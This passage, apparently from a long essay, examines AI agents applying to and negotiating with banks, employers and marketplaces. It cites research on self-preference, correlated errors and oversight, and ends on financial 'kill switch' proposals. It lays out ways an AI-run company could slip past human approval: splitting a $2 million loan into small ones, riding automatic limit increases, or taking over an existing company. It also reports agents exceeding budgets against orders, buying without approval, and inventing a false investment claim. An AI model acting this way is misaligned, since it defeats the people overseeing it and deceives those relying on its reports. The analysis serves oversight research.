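In the simplest case, one language model writes the application, another scores it, and the document is all they exchange. In a more active version, the bank's software asks questions, such as where the shop's money comes from, and the shop's agent answers. The two agents could also negotiate terms. The shop's agent might present a credential that identifies the owner and ask to take $50,000 a month in card payments, and the bank's agent might offer $10,000 a month until the shop has traded for six months.

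In hiring, job seekers already use AI models to improve their résumés, and employers use them to screen those résumés, according to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025).

In most screening by question and answer, one side is still a person. Jabarian and Henkel tested a voice agent that interviewed human applicants for real jobs. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) found that agents acting for consumers generally lagged behind those that financial firms were building for themselves, although shopping agents were advancing quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, needed the user's approval before it bought anything, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. That was in September 2025. Agents have become much more capable since, but there is still little public evidence that they routinely answer a bank's onboarding questions.

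AI agents have agreed on terms with each other mainly in experiments. Google has launched protocols that let agents communicate and make payments, so some of the infrastructure exists. But *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies had designed their shopping and customer service agents assuming a person would be at the other end.

### Résumés written by the model that reads them

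A language model may rate its own text above equally good text by people or other models, a tendency researchers call self-preference. To measure it, Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written on the site LiveCareer before language models were widely used. They removed each résumé's opening summary, typically about 50 words long, and had nine models write a new one from the rest of the document. They also gave the models a rough target length, because models often favour longer text. Each model then saw its own summary and the human one for the same candidate, in random order, and picked the one it judged stronger.

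Xu and colleagues define the bias as the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. If the first probability is p, the second is 1 − p, so the bias is 2p − 1. A model that chose at random would have a bias of zero. A bias of 82 percent means the model would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100.

Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, with a bias of 26 to 98 percent. Some of that could be good judgement, since a model may write a clearer summary than a job seeker, so the researchers controlled for features such as length, tone and sentence structure. In the latest version of the paper, the remaining bias was 67 to 82 percent for larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. (A conference abstract from October 2025 gave 68 to 92 percent.) It was 28 percent for the much smaller Mistral-7B, and the smallest model had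 no significant preference for its own summaries.

The researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where these people thought the human one was better. This makes it harder to attribute the models' preference to the quality of the summaries, although each person compared only 30 pairs. The preference also persisted when the models had only polished the human summary, as many applicants would ask them to.

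Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring by giving a model ten résumés and asking it to pick four finalists. Five résumés had summaries written by people, and five had the model's own summaries of the same candidates. Across 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the evaluator were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist. The gaps were largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

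This is close to the worst case for people who write their own résumés. Every AI-written summary in the pool came from the model judging it and competed with a human-written summary of the same candidate. Real applicants rarely face a rival with the same record, and differences in experience should count for more than 50 words at the top of the page. But employers with hundreds of similar applicants often need a tie-breaker, and a model's preference for its own writing favors applicants who used the same model.

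The researchers tried two remedies. One was an instruction not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The other was a majority vote among the large model and two small ones that had shown little self-preference.

| Model | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

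The vote may have succeeded partly by diluting the large model's bias. If the two small models tossed coins, the panel would pick the large model's own summary with probability 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), where p is the probability that the large model picks it. This would halve the bias, so GPT-4o's would fall from 82 to 41 percent without any improvement in judgement. The real panels did better than coins would have, but an employer that copies this remedy should check that its panel can still recognise a good candidate.

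### A taste that models share

In the main experiment, each model compared its own writing with a person's, so a model that favours all AI writing would produce the same result as one that favours only its own. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their summaries with those of other models, the results were much more mixed. After the controls for quality, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries, by 12 percent over GPT-4o's and 15.5 percent over Llama's. GPT-4o, however, preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

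*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader preference for AI writing, across descriptions of products, academic papers and films. Models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and picked the AI's description more often than human judges did. The comparison with human judges matters because an AI description may simply be better. An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), explains that the researchers counted a preference as bias only where it was stronger in the models than in people.

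The gap was very wide for products. People chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones only 36 percent of the time, while the five models chose them between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Those figures come from Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a reanalysis of the published data that tests whether each model had a special liking for its own text. The five models that chose between the descriptions had also written them, so Żatuchin could fit the equation

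y = μ + a + b + γ + e.

Here y is the share of trials in which a model chose the AI text over the human text. The average is μ, a is the general appeal of the model that wrote the text, b is how much the choosing model favors AI text of any kind, and e is noise. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own writing.

Across all three kinds of item, γ, the models' preference for their own writing, was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 5 points. A small preference is still possible, but it would be far smaller than the 41 to 59 point gap between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

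Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. However, the analysis uses the original researchers' public counts, so others can check it. A more serious limit is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Other research that Żatuchin reviews also has mixed results. When 20 models judged pairs of answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other one. Several studies found that models favour other models from the same developer by roughly 3 to 12 points.

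A preference shared across models helps an applicant more than each model's preference for its own text would. She doesn't need to know which model the gatekeeper uses, because that model may favour text from almost any other. For the same reason, separate gatekeepers may favour the same applicants without coordinating.

Elegant writing doesn't help much when an approval system doesn't evaluate prose. The bank's software scores the shop on its passport check and the age of an email address, so a better-written business plan doesn't change the score. Writing is more likely to matter to an employer, a grant committee, or a marketplace that asks sellers to describe their business. An AI system running the shop would presumably write its own applications, which would give it a small, unintended advantage over a human rival in those cases.

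### Agents that bargain with each other

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which up to 100 customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor among up to 300 businesses. Everyone had an AI agent, and all the customers and businesses were invented. An agent could search, send messages, propose an order or pay. The researchers scored each deal with the formula

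utility = V × F − P,

where V is what the customer would pay to have her needs met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the deal meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A customer who values dinner at $20 gains $9 from a suitable meal that costs $11. If she insisted on outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, she loses the whole $11.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool supplied the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary search, and longer lists lowered results further. In one restaurant market, going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

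The agents also accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. According to the paper, answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the advantage was only about 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 was choosing contractors. A business in such a market would gain more by answering faster than by improving its service.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate prices for real cars, electronics and houses, although no goods changed hands. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost and was told not to sell below it. The buyer's agent had a budget, which the researchers set at 80 percent of the wholesale cost in some rounds. In those rounds, no price could meet both limits, so at least one agent had to refuse.

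Most of the stronger models usually refused to exceed their budgets, but every model did so at least occasionally. The rate was 11.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.3 percent for GPT-3.5 and 0.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini, the lowest of the nine. Some buyers with plenty of money revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price. Others kept haggling after the seller named a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

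Weaker agents also got worse deals. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more and weaker sellers earned 7 to 14 percent less.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial at the AI company in which AI agents traded employees' belongings for real money. In interviews of less than ten minutes, 69 employees each told the company's model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and bargained on the company's messaging system. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

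Nobody could intervene once trading had begun, and the agents never asked anyone to approve a deal. One employee discovered at the exchange that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic fairly calls this an uncannily accurate reading of his taste, but he would surely have said no if the agent had asked.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, it gave some people a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than a Haiku agent, in a market with a median price of $12. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

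People didn't seem to notice when they were worse off. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. This matters for anyone who hopes that people will catch bad deals by reviewing what their agents have done, because these people had the results in front of them and knew the items well.

The employees had volunteered and were dealing with colleagues over ping-pong balls and plush toys, so the trial provides little evidence about hostile markets. In a footnote, Anthropic says its hands-off design doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents. Bansal and colleagues likewise suggest that agents should assist people instead of replacing them in high-stakes transactions.

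### Why a price is not an admission

In all three experiments, somebody had already let the agents in, so no agent had to decide whether another should be there. An agent joined Microsoft's simulated market by sending a name and a description, and the market sent back a token that let it trade. The researchers deliberately left the market open so that any agent could deal with any other. Zhu and colleagues paired a buyer with a seller, and Anthropic invited its own staff.

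Deciding whether to approve an applicant is different from negotiating terms that both sides can accept, because a gatekeeper sometimes has to turn down an applicant who would accept any terms. Two people haggling over a bicycle mostly affect each other, and if they agree on $50 instead of $60, the buyer gains the $10 that the seller loses. When a bank opens an account for a money launderer, both may be happy with the arrangement, but other people suffer. The law therefore forbids the bank from accepting some customers at any price.

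Some of the findings probably apply to approval decisions too. The clearest case is bargaining over the conditions of access, such as the shop's monthly card limit, because that is a negotiation over a number. If the shop's agent is much stronger than the bank's, the shop may get a higher limit than a person with the same record would, and the bank may not notice. Agents also tend to accept the first adequate offer. This could be a problem at a gate if they accepted the first adequate explanation too, though no one has shown that they would.

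The most relevant finding in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is that the agents that broke their limits had clear orders to reject the deal, but agreed to it after some haggling. A bank wouldn't want an agent like that deciding whom to admit. But the failures were rare in the better models, all of which are now more than a year old. A bank could also have an agent talk to the applicant while a fixed rule decides the outcome, so that the applicant's agent couldn't change the threshold, however persuasive it was.

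### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

A bank that deals with an applicant agent also needs to know whose agent it is. Some in the industry want to extend KYC to software under the name "know your agent". In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, an opinion piece in American Banker, Gorelov proposes that a bank first establish what the AI system is, where it came from and who owns it, then assess the risks and monitor the agent for as long as it has access. US rules against money laundering might require the bank to link every agent to a customer whose identity it has verified. The customer would have to consent to defined permissions and limits.

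Gorelov gives the example of a customer whose agent checks her account every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. The instruction is sensible, but fraud software that looks for departures from normal human behaviour can mistake the transfers for fraud. If the bank knows that an authorised agent is making them, it can judge them against her instructions.

In a related proposal, Google worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment protocol for agents. It uses cryptographically signed texts that Google calls mandates. The signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose the shop's owner signs a mandate that lets her agent spend up to $500 on packaging. A supplier could check the signature almost instantly, and the payment system could reject an order for $600.

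A valid mandate is good evidence that the owner authorised this agent to act within these limits. It doesn't show that she approved this order, or even knows about it, unless she signed for the order itself. A mandate with a hard limit would have stopped the agents that broke their budgets, but it wouldn't have stopped those that paid more than the list price while staying within budget, or prevented the second snowboard.

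A mandate also doesn't show who is really in charge. The two Americans who helped North Korean workers get jobs had genuine identities, and a verified person can front for an AI system as easily as for a foreign programmer. Gorelov also wants a bank to confirm that an agent is "aligned", meaning that its actions comply with regulatory, ethical and fiduciary standards. A signature can't prove that, so the bank would have to test the agent and keep monitoring it, and the developer could replace the underlying model a week later.

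According to Gorelov, American banks may not be liable under consumer protection rules for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes. An owner who signs a broad mandate to save time could therefore bear the loss from an act she never considered.

A credential lets a gatekeeper identify whom it would be admitting, but the gatekeeper can still refuse, even if the customer has authorised the agent. JP Morgan's customers can authorise an agent, for example, but the bank has said that it won't let outside agents act inside their accounts. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent involves a similar disagreement.

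### Who could still have said no

People designed every one of these arrangements, and each still has points where a person could refuse.

| Form of access | Who could refuse for the applicant | Who could refuse for the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes, another scores | The person who reads the text before sending it | An employee who reads the file before the approval |
| An agent answers questions | The owner, if the agent brings difficult questions to her | An employee, if the software refers unusual answers |
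| Two agents settle terms | The owner, if the agent must ask before it commits her | An employee, if large commitments need a signature |

In hiring, people still fill both places in the first row. An applicant can read the summary a chatbot wrote and throw it away, and someone at the company normally meets her before offering a job. Using AI on both sides changes who reaches that meeting and may unfairly remove people who write their own résumés, but it doesn't complete a hire.

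When two AI agents settle terms, a person can refuse them only if someone has built in a pause for approval. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT Agent by requiring approval for purchases. Anthropic deliberately left one out of Project Deal, so people could only set instructions beforehand and see the results afterwards. But a pause reduces the time that automation saves, and an owner who has approved 200 small orders may approve the next one without reading it.

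The two columns of the table don't offer the same protection. A person on the applicant's side can stop the agent from overspending or sending a false answer in her name, and she has every reason to, but she also wants the account. The permission argument relies on someone on the gatekeeper's side who has no stake in the applicant's success or stands to lose by it. A careful owner who approves everything her agent sends to the bank doesn't replace a bank employee who might refuse it.

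If an AI system applied for itself, no human would be involved on the applicant's side. Know-your-agent rules would help the permission argument in this case. A bank that required a verified customer behind every agent would refuse an AI system that had none, so the system would first have to find a person willing to be the named customer. The bank could refuse automatically, using a standing rule that someone had written with AI applicants in mind.

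But that person might do very little. Suppose the owner signs a mandate in March that lets her agent open any account the shop needs. In June the agent applies to a second bank, whose software checks her identity, the signature and the agent's answers to eleven questions, then opens the account in under a minute. The owner could have refused to sign the mandate, and a manager at the bank could have refused to approve the rule for agents with valid mandates. Neither of them knew about the application when it arrived.

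## How separate approvals add up to power

A second bank account doesn't give the shop much power. A mistake like this need not defeat the permission argument, because the argument relies on many separate approvals and the optimist expects somebody to refuse one of them. How likely that is depends on whether the applicant needs every approval or just one, and on whether the approvers make the same mistakes.

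### Chains and choices

In a chain, the applicant needs every approval. The shop can't trade without a registered company, a bank account and a way to take payments, so a single refusal stops it. In a choice, the applicant needs only one approval, so if the shop applies to five banks for an account, it can still get one when four refuse.

Suppose five approval checks each have a 30 percent chance of rejecting a particular bad applicant. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five approve is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so the checks stop the applicant about 83 percent of the time. If all five rely on the same score from the same vendor, they all give the same result and stop the applicant only 30 percent of the time, the same as a single check.

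Independent decisions help an applicant who needs only one approval. If five banks each refuse a bad applicant 30 percent of the time and decide independently, all five refuse only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.3^5), so a bad applicant who tries them all almost always gets approved. If the banks all rely on the same judgement, applying to more of them doesn't help, and all five refuse 30 percent of the time.

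| Chance of keeping the bad applicant out | Independent judgements | One shared judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of five gates | 83% | 30% |
| Choice of five gates | 0.2% | 30% |

Real gates probably fall between fully shared and fully separate judgement. If the five gates share a judgement in half of all cases and judge separately in the rest, the chain, which requires all five approvals, stops the applicant about 57 percent of the time. The choice, which requires only one approval, stops the applicant about 15 percent of the time.

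Most applicants face a mixture of the two. The shop, for example, needs both a bank and a payment company but can pick from many of each. Suppose it can try five institutions at each of five steps, and all 25 judge independently. It then fails to get through all five steps only about 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when it had one attempt at each step. If all institutions at the same step share one judgement, but each step's judgement is independent of the others, the figure goes back up to 83 percent. Agreement among banks therefore helps keep a bad applicant out, but it doesn't help if banks make the same mistakes as payment companies.

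### Where the idea comes from

A farmer who plants one variety of a crop everywhere can lose the whole harvest to a single disease. Computer security researchers borrowed this analogy, and legal scholars later applied it to credit scoring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) turned it into a mathematical model of screening, which later studies of hiring build on.

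In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from an algorithm, which gives both firms the same list. The firms pick in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can be more accurate than either evaluator and both firms can be right to buy its ranking, yet both can still end up with worse hires on average than if neither had bought it.

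The proof starts with an algorithm that is as accurate as a human evaluator. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the firm does better with its own evaluator, because when it picks second, an independent evaluation is more useful than the next name on the algorithm's list. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better by using it too. At some level of accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either.

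At that level, a firm whose rival has the algorithm does equally well with its own evaluator or the algorithm. But a firm with an evaluator does better if its rival also uses an evaluator, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available. Both firms would therefore gain if they both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm were very slightly more accurate, each firm would strictly prefer to buy it whatever the other did, even though both would still be better off without it.

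The later paper *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a hiring market can lose in its model and concludes, more optimistically, that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Both papers are about firms competing for good candidates, which is a different problem from keeping out a dangerous one. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's reasoning suggests why a bank might choose a shared screening system that is better for the bank, even if it weakens the whole set of gates.

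### Evidence that gates share their judgements

The best evidence about real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model built for the position then recommended them or didn't. The models turned down 41.8 percent of applications on average, and employers typically rejected those applicants without considering them further.

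Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3 percent. This comparison is rough because some positions were stricter than others, but the researchers' own baseline allowed for that, and the actual figure was still significantly higher. Among the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, but that is only about 21 people, so the figure is much less reliable.

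The researchers then ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment, in which 108 large American companies received about 83,000 invented applications. These companies probably had few vendors in common, and applicants failed everywhere they applied about as often as they would have if each company had decided independently.

Few of the pymetrics applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, but the vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so different models evaluated the same record. Applying widely could still work, but it took more attempts. When the researchers had 495 models evaluate 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. In a simulation where people applied for a realistic range of jobs, they had to try 25 models before their chance of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1 percent, compared with 10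 if the models had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so some of these shared refusals may have been correct. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary for general readers, they suggest that the more a single vendor dominates an industry, the more likely it is that some people get shut out.

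Having gatekeepers buy from different vendors may not help much if the vendors use language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options, models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. Across 71 models, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

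Correlated errors are mistakes that different gates make on the same cases because they use the same or similar models. Models from the same company shared more of these errors. More accurate models also shared more of them, even when they came from different companies. A gatekeeper that upgrades to a better model may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them with other gatekeepers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 had ranked people at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, and all the firms advertised the same job, which makes agreement more likely.

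Sending more applications also helped less when firms shared a model. Someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to get a job if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if every firm used the same model. Sharing had some advantages. Applicants who received offers tended to get several, so they could take the job they liked best. Firms also made their best hires with each AI company's latest model, although those models agreed with each other more than a random selection of models did.

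Models can agree for good reasons. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions. At least nine of the ten rejected the same applicant in 5.6 percent of cases before post-training and 17.3 percent after it. This was mainly because the post-trained models agreed more about skills, degrees and job history, which is what an employer would want. But they also shared a bias against older applicants. At least nine of them rejected 20.1 percent of older applicants, compared with 14.5 percent of younger ones.

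The same pattern appears outside hiring. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could affect the figures.

None of this research shows whether banks, payment companies and marketplaces approve the same bad customers, and there seems to be no public study that does. But if each gate keeps refusing the same share of applicants, any increase in the share refused by both comes with an equal increase in the share approved by both. Suppose two independent gates each refuse 30 percent of applicants. Then 9 percent of applicants are refused by both and 49 percent are approved by both. If the gates start to agree more, so that 20 percent are refused by both, each refuses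 another 10 percent that the other approves, which leaves 60 percent approved by both.

### An AI-run company at seven gates

Suppose the shop's owner tells her AI system to set up a second company, which will design and sell air-quality monitors, and to run it with as little help from her as possible.

The first step is registering a company. In most American states, the registration office mainly checks that the form is complete and the name is free, and nobody there judges whether the company should exist. An AI system gains a lot from this step, because a registered company can own property and sign contracts, and its owner usually isn't liable for its debts. One US state wants to go further and let AI set up and run an entire business with only one human involved, according to *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026).

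Next, the company needs a bank account to hold and send money. At many banks, software approves ordinary applicants and staff see only the exceptions. Meow, an American company that sells banking services, markets directly to AI agents. In April, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) announced on Meow's site that an agent could open an account, issue cards and send money. In May, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company and Open Your Business Bank Account* (Arvanaghi, 2026) added that an agent could now register the company in the same conversation.

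Meow's *The One-Prompt Business*, an undated page on the same site, claims less. It calls the product "orchestration assistance", sends the user to other firms for the registration, and says the federal tax number needed for the bank account typically takes one to two weeks to arrive. The page may just be older than the May announcement. All three sources are marketing, so they show that a company wants AI systems to get through these approvals easily, but not how many have.

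To sell anything, the company must also take card payments. A payment company's software can usually accept a small business quickly and watch it for fraud afterwards. If the software wrongly accepts a business, customers may pay for monitors that never arrive. Under30CEO's *AI Agents for Business* describes a product from the American firm ZenBusiness in which agents build a website and connect it to the payment company Stripe, but wait for the owner to approve each step. Payments can also bypass the card companies. The Miami Herald, citing the cryptocurrency site DailyCoin, reports that one payment protocol for agents had handled more than $600 million by early 2026. That figure is second-hand and doesn't measure how many of the agents had an attentive owner.

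Cloud computing probably matters most to an ambitious AI system, since it needs computers to run and could use more to run extra copies of itself. A small customer can generally sign up online with a valid card and start with low limits. A customer that wants thousands of advanced chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team, so people decide whether to provide the amounts that would matter most.

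The company now needs engineers to build a prototype. People decide whether to give this approval, because every contractor can turn the job down. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes an AI agent managing construction of an automated biotech laboratory for two founders based in Helsinki. The agent has a budget of about $500,000 and handles everything from buying instruments to instructing contractors. Contractors do the physical work for an AI system, so their refusals could be a valuable check. But a person hired to fit the ventilation wants to be paid and has little reason to ask who designed the laboratory.

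At the marketplace, listing the monitors gives the company access to millions of buyers. Software probably handles most new sellers, as it does most new accounts on other platforms. Some evidence suggests that such software can refuse AI applicants. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff created with AI agents in nearly every job. He gave each agent a LinkedIn profile, and LinkedIn quickly banned all but one under its policy against bots. The remaining agent, Kyle, collected more than 300 connections before LinkedIn banned him too.

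Finally, the company asks a bank for $2 million to build a factory. Software might approve a small loan by itself, but a bank will usually have a person, and often a committee, decide on one this large. The bank could lose $2 million, and a few days of an employee's time costs little by comparison. A loan officer would want to see accounts and contracts and to meet the owner, and the applicant might fail these checks. Kyle told people that HurumoAI had raised a seven-figure investment, which was false, so a loan officer who asked for proof would have found none. Ratliff estimated that his agents made up about 10 percent of what they told him.

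### Whether people at the large gates are enough

An optimist can accept that most of these gates will be automated and still have a good argument, because the chain stops a bad applicant at least as often as its strongest gate does. Suppose the six earlier gates share one judgement, which refuses a bad applicant 30 percent of the time. If the loan officer independently refuses it 80 percent of the time, the chain stops it 86 percent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.2). Society could automate nearly all approvals and lose little protection, provided that people kept deciding about large loans, large amounts of computing and anything else that is dangerous in itself. British financial firms are reluctant to let AI agents approve customer outcomes, which suggests that institutions may do roughly this without being told to.

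The calculation works only if the company needs the loan. It could instead fund its growth from sales, while a payment company's software raises its limit as its record improves. If the limit starts at $10,000 a month and doubles every six months, it reaches $640,000 a month after three years. The increase takes six automatic approvals, each doubling the limit for a customer with a good record, and nobody has to decide to trust an AI-run company with that much money. Doubling the limit for customers with good records is a sensible rule for almost everyone the payment company serves.

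A company could also split a large request into small ones. Forty loans of $50,000 add up to the same $2 million, and software might approve each of them. Arvanaghi advertises something close to the structure this would need, in which each agent runs its own company with its own account and card. The lenders' best defence would be to share information. The scheme would probably fail quickly if the same owner's name appeared on all 40 applications and every lender could see the other 39, but it might well succeed if each lender relied only on its own file.

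An AI system could also avoid most of the separate approvals if its developer bought an established company for it to run. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI system real authority to double the company's revenue. An established company already has bank accounts, suppliers and a credit history. People would have to agree to the sale, but they would be judging Skyfall as a buyer. The AI system could then use permissions that other people had earned over many years.

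However, small approvals don't automatically add up to power. A hundred empty bank accounts are worth very little, and the money to fill them has to come from customers who could buy from somebody else. HurumoAI had some users for its app but no income when Rock-Torcivia wrote about it. Its agents once responded to Ratliff's joke about a company outing by exchanging more than 150 messages about venues and dates. Better systems will waste less time, but they will still face competitors, and many of those will have AI systems too. The accumulation objection is therefore strongest for a company that is good at its business, which is also the kind of company least likely to give a gatekeeper a reason to refuse.

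The strength of the optimist's reply depends on whether an applicant can avoid or divide the grants that people still control. Money is easy to divide, so people who decide only about large loans would mostly stop companies in too much of a hurry to take out many small ones. A very large cluster of advanced chips is much harder to assemble from small orders, at least if sellers track their buyers, and a licence to handle dangerous materials can't be divided. The people who approve those sales and licences could stop an AI system that had got past every bank and marketplace.

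Even these people may never have to decide whether to admit an AI system, because a human owner has usually decided already. In the Helsinki case, two identifiable people, the company's founders, chose to give an agent control of a $500,000 budget. This is real human permission, even though the firm selling the instruments didn't think about the agent's role. Founders who watch what their agent buys are also in a good position to stop it.

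But an owner's permission also links approvals that otherwise look independent. The registry, the bank, the payment company, the marketplace and the lender all check who is behind the air-quality company, and all of them get the same woman's name and documents, much as the pymetrics models all judged a single set of game results. Even if the five institutions bought their software from different vendors, her genuine passport and clean record would count in the company's favour at each one. She decided once, before the first application, to let an AI system run the company. If she stops reading the system's reports a year later, the company still has its accounts, its contractors and its place on the marketplace.

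## Human control through rules, audits and withdrawal of access

The bank that opened the air-quality company's account can also close it. The marketplace can remove the company's listings and the payment company can lower its limit, even if nobody at either read its application. Someone who accepts that software now makes most approvals can therefore still defend the permission argument by saying that people now give permission in other ways. They no longer judge each applicant, but they set the software's rules, audit some of its decisions, answer for them in court and can withdraw access.

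### Five powers over an automated gate

People write standing rules and set thresholds, such as the highest risk score the software may accept, before the gatekeeper grants access. Afterwards, people can audit a sample of past decisions for mistakes or withdraw access. Courts also impose liability, or legal responsibility for harm, afterwards, but the fear of it can make people careful beforehand.

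| Power | When it acts | What it could do about the air-quality company |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rule | Before the grant | Refuse companies that no person runs from day to day |
| Setting a threshold | Before the grant | Refuse every company with a risk score above 10 |
| Auditing a sample | After the grant | Reveal that the software accepted an AI-run company |
| Imposing liability | After the grant, with some effect before it | Make the bank pay for harm it should have prevented |
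| Withdrawing access | After the grant | Close the account |

A rule can stop an applicant before it does any harm, but only if whoever wrote the rule foresaw the problem. Audits and withdrawal of access require less foresight, but they may come too late. For example, if a bank closes a company's account, the company keeps whatever it has already bought.

Auditing a few files can affect every customer, because a person who studies them closely can then change a rule that covers everyone. Suppose a bank's software opens 40,000 accounts in a year, 40 of them for companies run by AI systems. An employee reads 1,000 of the files, chosen at random, and spends an hour and a half on each. The chance that she reads at least one of the 40 is about 64 percent (1 − 0.975^40). If she recognises what she has found, the bank can add a question to its form and ask all its existing customers the same question.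 Random audits are better at finding common problems than a single dangerous customer, because if only one such company had an account, the chance that she would read its file would be 2.5 percent.

### Denton's case for cutting off the money

In an emergency, the most important power would be the power to withdraw access. Peter Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), proposes using it through the financial system. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and wrote this for its staff blog, where posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the Bank's.

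Denton points out that an AI agent can do much more with money than without it. It can hire people for tasks it can't do itself, advertise, or buy computing power to run copies of itself. Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the advanced chips developers need to train a model, because chips are easy to detect, sellers can withhold them, and few companies make them. Denton wants a similar way to control what a model does after its release, and he thinks money offers one.

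A large share of payments passes through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which can observe transactions and block them. Laws on money laundering, customer checks and sanctions already require these institutions to watch for illegal payments and stop them. Denton argues that if AI agents come to depend on companies such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, withdrawing access could work as a "de facto 'kill switch'". Enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect, as long as it made bad behaviour difficult enough.

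His suggested rules would limit accounts that agents control but leave people's own finances alone. Owners might have to register those accounts, and regulators could cap the amounts or restrict what the agents may buy. Banks could flag unusual activity for someone to examine. Authorities could also prepare powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. Governments could relax the rules if the fears about agents proved exaggerated.

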